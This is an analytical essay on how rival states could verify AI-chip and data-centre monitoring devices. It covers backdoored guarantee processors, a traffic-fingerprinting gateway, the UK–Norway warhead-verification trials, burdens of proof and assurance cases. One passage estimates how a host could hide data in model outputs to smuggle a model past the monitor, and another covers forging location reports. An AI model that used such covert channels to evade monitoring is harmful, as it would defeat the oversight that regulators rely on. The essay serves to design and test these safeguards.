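Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several ways to convince rivals that a device has no backdoor. The rivals could review an existing design together and demand a reason for every choice. But a subtle flaw might survive the review. For example, people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The rivals could instead design the device together from the start. This would be most useful for the device's enclosure, because mathematical proofs help less with physical defences than with software.

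If the two states can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would do the same calculations, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in one processor couldn't then be used to forge a report unless the other had it too. But one side could disrupt the other's work by making its own processor give a different answer, and both sides would have to trust the part that compares the answers.

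Even a perfect design does not show that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

The chance that a random sample includes a compromised device would be over 99% if there were 5,000 of them, but only 0.1% if there were one. A single compromised device may be enough to steal a valuable AI model, whereas secret training runs need many chips. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training runs than at preventing theft. Its value also depends on examiners recognising a compromised device.

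### Recording traffic without a trusted processor

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the problem of a jointly trusted chip. Their proposal, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, monitors the connection between a data centre and the outside world:

1. All traffic in and out passes through a gateway. Physical monitoring ensures that there is no other route.
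2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message where the host could hide information, such as arbitrary identification numbers. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a hidden signal.
3. The gateway computes a *hash* of the contents, a short code that almost certainly changes if the contents change.
4. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the host stores the data.
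5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and the host must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the computations to check the host's account of them, without showing the data to the inspectors.

Each side controls some of the gateway's processors and watches the other's through *optical splitters*, simple components that divide the light in a fibre so that both sides get a copy of the data. This lets the host confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and lets the inspectors confirm that the host has not altered the hashes.

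The replacement numbers in step 2 must be random, because anyone who chose them could use them to send messages. So each side commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the two strings, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If at least one side chose its bits at random, the result is random too.

This design greatly reduces what the two sides have to demonstrate to each other. They mainly have to agree that the splitters work, which engineers on both sides can test. Neither has to show that its processors are free of backdoors or that an enclosure would withstand attack by a national laboratory.

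They still need to establish that data can leave only through the gateway, even though a host might send signals by radio or through power lines. They also need the secure facility for rerunning computations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The gateway stops the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but it does not directly prevent the work itself.

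The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. Reruns of a model may differ slightly from the original, so the checkers have to tolerate small discrepancies, which a host could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each *token* (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At this rate, a host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. The leak would shrink if developers made their models' calculations exactly repeatable, and some have already made progress on this.

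Cankaya and colleagues have so far built only a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much, though other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that work at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, and they want security specialists to attack the design.

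### The UK–Norway exercises

Governments have already tried to build a monitoring device that two states could trust. In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began studying how inspectors could, without learning a warhead's secrets, confirm that a country had dismantled it. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the instrument they developed, an *information barrier*. It measures the gamma radiation from a sealed container, compares it with what the declared material should produce, shows a green or red light, and deletes the measurements.

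Because the inspectors see only a coloured light, they have to trust the electronics. The two countries therefore designed the instrument together, and each built a prototype from standard commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, and could then check the modules for alterations. After the measurement, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data.

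In June 2009 Britain and Norway tried both prototypes at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear state and Britain played the inspectors. The imitation bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for the real material, so nobody risked revealing how to make a weapon. Both prototypes worked, which showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could jointly design such an instrument and use it in an inspection. The exercise did not test for cheating, because the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility and the inspectors did not verify that it was genuine.

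The next exercise, in December 2010, went less well. The UK hosted it at a British nuclear weapons site, and Norway acted as inspector. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering information. The inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the container was made, so they could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work. They also wondered whether the host could "spoof" the measurement. The successful test in 2009 could not resolve these doubts, because they were about the building and the container.

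The team tested the instrument on real plutonium in 2012, improved its analysis, and tested it again in 2014. By 2015 the instrument could confirm in a laboratory that a sample contained weapons-grade plutonium, but the two countries were still working out how to interpret a reading from an unknown object in a working facility. At a 2011 workshop, participants from the US and 12 non-nuclear states had agreed that "major development is still required" before all parties could have confidence in such technology.

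The UK and Norway are also allies, and neither had a reason to cheat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily even allies' confidence in the process could be disrupted. Rivals would presumably find it harder to maintain that confidence.

### Whether the rival has to attack the device

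There is a good argument that a demonstration persuades a rival state only if the rival is allowed to attack the device. A government knows the skill and budget of its own team, but not how hard the other side's engineers tried to break the device. It can therefore judge much better how strong the evidence is when its own team fails.

A host that found a way to forge reports would have every reason to keep it secret, so its silence should not reassure the inspectors. The inspectors should try to forge reports themselves, while the host should take the device apart to look for leaks and sabotage. Even if the inspectors fail, the host might still succeed, because its team might be better.

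The host could also offer an untampered device for testing and install rigged ones. To prevent this, the inspectors should choose which devices to test. Suppose the host delivers ten and the inspectors take five at random to dismantle. They have a 50% chance of picking the rigged device if there is one, and a 1 in 252 chance of missing them all if there are five.

A rival state does not always need to attack a device itself before accepting it. Watching a mechanism run can convince it that the mechanism is feasible. In the Oxford design, the two sides can also check much of the gateway's behaviour by observing it, so they have less need to attack each other's processors. And a government may accept a device it has not attacked if inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably catch serious cheating anyway.

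Letting a rival attack a device is also risky, because the rival may find flaws and keep them secret. Aarne and Petrie discuss the oversight of chip production, where they want intelligence agencies to attempt break-ins and earn rewards for succeeding. They argue that keeping the system's workings secret gains little, since the main opponents are the participating states, which would know how it works anyway. Openness at least lets independent researchers find flaws too. The same argument applies to the devices.

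The argument is weaker for smugglers, who might otherwise never see the design, and for devices that share parts with ordinary chips. A rival that found a flaw in Nvidia's standard security hardware could use it against companies worldwide, which might be worth far more than any reward for reporting it. A separate guarantee processor used for nothing else would therefore be safer to hand over.

States could protect their secrets much as the British and Norwegians did with cobalt-60. They could give each other spare devices running a publicly available AI model, and each side's attackers could try to steal the signing key or forge a report. This would test the hardware without exposing a secret model. It would not resolve doubts like those the Norwegian inspectors had in 2010, because those depended on the site. To resolve such doubts, each government would have to let the other examine real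 data centres, including how the devices are installed and what else connects to them.

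## Who has to prove what

A government has to decide what to assume about a rival's monitoring device before its own team has attacked it. Export officials have the same problem with location checks. Some supporters say officials should trust the checks unless somebody demonstrates an attack, while some critics want somebody to show first that no attack exists.

The *burden of proof* determines who must produce evidence, and the *standard of proof* determines how much is enough. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person making a claim only has to show that it is more likely true than false. Judges have to explain both the burden and the standard to a jury, and a wrong explanation can be grounds for appeal, according to the textbook chapter *Burden and Standard of Proof*.

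People arguing about AI chips often say who has to prove something without saying how much evidence would be enough. Critics who say "prove that it is secure" can then always ask for more.

Lawyers also divide the burden itself. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three kinds:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence, so that there is an issue to decide.
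- The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the court by the end of the case. Whoever has this burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive.
- The *tactical burden* falls on whoever would probably lose if nobody offered any more evidence. It can move back and forth many times.

Two sides can have different burdens on the same issue. In a British murder trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to prove that the killing was not in self-defence.

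A similar division would work well for chips. Developers who want officials to rely on a mechanism would have to persuade them that it is secure. Critics would only have to raise a specific doubt and offer some evidence for it, such as a published attack on a chip with similar defences. Developers would not have to answer the general objection that anything can be hacked.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that people are too quick to put a heavier burden of proof on one side. When the aim is to find the truth, everyone should give reasons for their claims, and usually neither view should win by default. A heavier burden makes more sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is safe, its owner should have to show that it is, because a fall is much worse than an uncleaned gutter.

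The handyman need not believe the ladder is unsafe. Courts treat defendants as innocent without taking a position on whether they are. Similarly, an official can refuse to rely on an untested location check without an opinion on whether smugglers could fake it.

### What each claim requires

Anyone who says a mechanism is secure should state a threat model and let people attack the mechanism. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that companies already sell the technology behind 15 of them. But the survey's readiness ratings apply only to the opponents that each mechanism's designers had in mind. For example, software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their training. Ansari therefore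 rates it as ready for cooperative data centres, but not for uncooperative ones.

Once a mechanism has a working prototype, anyone who says the mechanism is infeasible has to respond to that evidence. They need only name a condition that the real system must meet and the prototype did not, such as checking 100,000 chips with at most 100 false alarms. The tactical burden of proof then returns to the developers. But if a later prototype meets the condition, the critic should drop the objection and not substitute a harder condition.

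Anyone who predicts that a mechanism will be broken should say who will break it, and at what cost or by when. Otherwise, as Herley showed, no observation could refute the prediction. For example, "A university team with $100,000 and five H100s will extract a signing key by the end of 2027" would be refuted if no such team had done so by then.

Saying that developers have not shown their mechanism to be secure is a smaller claim than saying it is insecure. A critic can support the smaller claim by pointing to the missing tests, without having to break the mechanism.

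### How sure officials should be

The standard of proof should depend on what happens if officials are wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a mechanism is secure enough for its job. Let *B* be the benefit of relying on it if it is, and *H* the harm of relying on it if it is not, both compared with not relying on it. On average, relying on it is better when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

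If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil case. The old saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail implies that *H* is at least 100 times *B*, so the threshold is at least 100/101, or about 99%.

The same location check can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another. The ratios here are invented:

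| Use of the location check | Harm if it is broken, relative to the benefit if it is secure | Required probability that it is secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add it and keep all existing inspections | One quarter | 20% |
| Use it to replace most inspections | 9 times | 90% |
| Use it to justify selling chips that are now banned | 99 times | 99% |

In the earlier example, a team with a 90% chance of finding a flaw if one existed failed in its attack, which left a 9% chance that there was a flaw. That risk would be just low enough to justify replacing inspections, but too high to justify relaxing the export ban. O'Gara and colleagues likewise expect that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls.

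Car makers and aircraft software developers have industry standards that specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers of frontier AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much is enough. A developer that wants to sell its system has a reason to stop checking early, so the regulator should set the threshold for location checks.

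### Three rules for deciding under uncertainty

One rule is to treat every mechanism as insecure until somebody shows otherwise. The best argument for it is that some mistakes are hard to notice or undo. Forged location reports look genuine, and a government cannot recall exported chips. A mechanism's developers also know more about it than officials do and gain if officials accept it, so officials have good reason to make the developers show that it is secure.

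If the rule leads officials to reject a mechanism that works, they lose a useful check and smugglers keep using the gaps in present enforcement. Unlike a handyman who stays safe by not climbing a ladder, an official who rejects a location check still has a smuggling problem. The rule therefore suits decisions to give up some existing protection, such as cutting inspections, relaxing export limits or relying on one device to verify a treaty. It also needs a standard that a good mechanism could meet, so it can't require proof that no attack exists.

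A more permissive rule is to adopt a mechanism if it improves on present enforcement. Supporters of this rule can reasonably argue that a location check should not be rejected because some smugglers could beat it, since nobody expects customs officers to catch every smuggler. Officials can also test for an improvement. For example, they could require location checks from a random 500 out of 1,000 foreign buyers, then make surprise visits to all 1,000. If chips are missing at 50 of the buyers without location checks but only 25 of those with them, the checks probably made a difference, because a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if they had no effect.

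Even this result could be misleading. Smugglers might have moved their orders to the unchecked buyers, in which case the trial would overstate how much a universal check would reduce smuggling. They might also find a way to defeat the check a year later. The main risk of this rule is that officials keep paying for a check that has stopped working or, worse, start to trust it. The rule suits additions that are cheap, easy to reverse and not an excuse for cutting something else. A software location check alongside existing inspections is one example.

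The third option is to adopt a mechanism in stages, with tests between them. Suppose officials are 50% sure that a location check is secure. Relying on it would gain them $10 million if it is and lose them $20 million if it is not. If they relied on it now, the average result would be

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5 million,

so they would be right to refuse. But suppose that for $1 million they can buy a test with a 90% chance of finding any flaw, and that they rely on the check only if it passes. The average result is then

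0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $3 million.

Neither immediate adoption nor permanent refusal does as well.

Delay is also a problem because chips take years to design and replace. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on these mechanisms cannot just react to events, and that researchers should aim to give governments tools they can later choose whether to use. Ansari adds that governments can require new features largely because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last. Ansari would start with domestic rules that use existing technology, then seek agreements between two countries, and later a broad treaty. Waiting for the ideal treaty would leave a gap while AI capabilities are growing fastest.

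Adoption in stages can also fail. Officials who have already spent a lot on a mechanism may pass it when it should have failed its test. A smuggler who has found an attack may save it until officials have cut inspections, so a trial without attacks does not guarantee that there will be none after deployment. The tests also have to come before the decisions that depend on them, unlike the estimate of evasion costs in the June version of the Chip Security Act. Still, adoption in stages is probably the best rule for most new mechanisms, provided that officials apply the strict rule whenever the next stage would remove an existing protection.

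### Burdens that are too strict or too loose

A strict burden of proof can protect a bad status quo. Dare and Kingsbury describe how two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting evidence in 1983 that a bacterium was linked to stomach ulcers, which most specialists blamed on acid. A conference of Australian gastroenterologists rejected only eight of 67 reports, and Marshall's was one of them. A controlled trial supported the bacterial theory in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

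Dare and Kingsbury think the specialists put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory, but they mention a partial defence. The existing drugs were safe and healed about 95% of patients within weeks, so doctors had some reason to be wary of antibiotics with side effects. Export officials have less reason to protect present enforcement, given how many chips smugglers appear to have moved. The best protection against an impossible burden is to publish the standard before the tests, so that developers who meet it can insist on a decision.

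A loose burden of proof can entrench a measure that does not work. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of rules that passwords must contain capitals, digits and special characters. Two researchers recommended such characters in 1978, expecting people to choose more random passwords. They also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people chose. For three decades, organisations worked hard to make users comply, but hardly anyone checked whether the rules worked. When researchers obtained data, they found that the rules did not have the expected effect.

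Officials could give each mechanism an expiry date. A location check, for example, might lapse after three years unless its supporters produced new evidence from surprise visits and fresh attacks. Supporters would then have to prove regularly that it still works, and useless measures would not pile up.

### Who can run the decisive test

Outsiders may be unable to prove what is asked of them if the chipmaker has all the documents. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, studied the protected mode of Nvidia's H100. The system was very complicated, Nvidia had left many technical details undocumented, and most of the relevant software was closed-source. The researchers had to work out what the system's parts did by intercepting messages between those parts and reading patents written in abstract legal language.

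The researchers could not establish the exact details of attestation, which a conference talk attributed to one security processor inside the chip and Nvidia's patents attributed to another. Their equipment also did not support the protected mode across several GPUs. They still found security problems, which they reported to Nvidia, so outsiders can learn a good deal without help. But if a similar team found nothing, that would be weaker evidence of security than the same result from a team with full documentation, because the team without it might have spent most of its time finding out how the chip works.

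Who should have the burden when one side has the information? Dare and Kingsbury discuss two everyday cases with opposite answers:

- Taxpayers usually have to prove their income, because they keep the records. If they cannot or will not, the tax collector's estimate stands.
- Buyers of used cars usually have to look for faults themselves. The seller knows the car better but has a motive to keep quiet, while the buyer has a motive to find out.

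The work of testing a chip's security should be divided between the chipmaker and independent attackers. The chipmaker has the records, so it should supply documentation, source code and enough spare chips for attackers to ruin some. Independent attackers should do the testing because they have the motive to find faults. They could sign agreements to protect trade secrets, as long as the chipmaker could not stop them from publishing the result.

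If a chipmaker calls its mechanism secure but refuses access to it, officials should treat the claim as unproven. Likewise, if a chipmaker calls a mandate infeasible but withholds the information needed to check this, officials should use their own estimate, as a tax collector would.

### What a demonstration should report

A report on a demonstration should let readers see which claim it supports and how strongly. It should include at least:

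1. The claim and the threat model, with a date before testing began. For example: "A company with $1 million, 20 chips and six months cannot make a chip report the wrong country."
2. Who the attackers were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had. Readers need to know whether they could open the chip and read its documentation.
3. How much effort they made, including working hours, money, equipment and ruined chips.
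4. Every attack they tried, including the failures. Dangerous details can go in a confidential annex, and the maker can have a fixed period to fix flaws before publication.
5. The result that would end the project, or at least rule out the proposed use. For example: "If any team can fake locations for less than $5,000 per chip, we will stop proposing this as a replacement for inspections."

Developers will most want to leave out the last item. Herley and van Oorschot recommend asking researchers the scientist John Platt's question about what experiment would disprove their hypothesis. Critics should also say what result would lead them to withdraw their objection.

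Voluntary standards may not achieve much. Herley and van Oorschot cite a security workshop whose organisers spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses. The effort had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers. A government is in a stronger position, since it can disregard demonstrations that lack this information when deciding whether to rely on a mechanism.

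### Assurance cases

A mechanism may need dozens of tests, and officials have to see how the tests fit together. An *assurance case* is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known doubts. People often call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, say its purpose is to provide justifiable confidence that a claim about a critical property, such as security, is true.

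Suppose the main claim is that a company with $1 million cannot make an H100 in China appear to be in Malaysia. Part of an imaginary assurance case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such a company cannot copy the chip's signing key | Two outside teams tried for six months and failed | Neither team had full documentation |
| The landmarks are where the regulator thinks they are | Inspectors visited them | A cloud company moved some of its servers afterwards |
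| A fast enough reply rules out China | Calculation using the speed of light in a vacuum | None known |
| The register lists the right key for each chip | Factory records and a random sample | Nobody has checked chips sold before the register began |

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. In the first row, the evidence is that two teams failed, but the supporting claim covers any company with $1 million. Whoever writes the assurance case has to justify the step from the evidence to the claim in writing, which makes it harder to pass off a successful demonstration as proof of security.

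*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives doubts a formal role and calls them *defeaters*. Until a doubt is resolved, the claim it concerns is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that claim, up to the main one. If investigation confirms the doubt, the developers must fix the problem or, if it is minor enough, openly accept it as a remaining risk. If investigation refutes the doubt, it can stay in the document with the reasons, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

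One way to summarise this evidence in a number, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is to report how many doubts have been resolved out of the total, such as eight out of ten. But the method does not define how much each resolved doubt should add to our confidence. The two unresolved doubts could be the ones that matter, and developers could improve the score by raising trivial doubts and answering them.

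Probabilities are more informative but demanding. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case arguing that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks, which had seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 70%. Both calculations assume that the parts are independent. Adding separate arguments for the same claim can instead raise confidence, because the claim can still hold if one of them fails.

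An assurance case can also become an exercise in persuasion. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write one for their own system will tend to look for evidence that it is safe. They recommend assigning challengers to find faults, drawn first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. In one example they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system might launch by accident. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

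Some experts fear that without thorough outside review, a safety case could become a "box-checking exercise". For AI chips, a regulator could let outside challengers add their doubts to the safety case. The developer could then mark a doubt as resolved only if the challengers agreed or the regulator ruled that it was.
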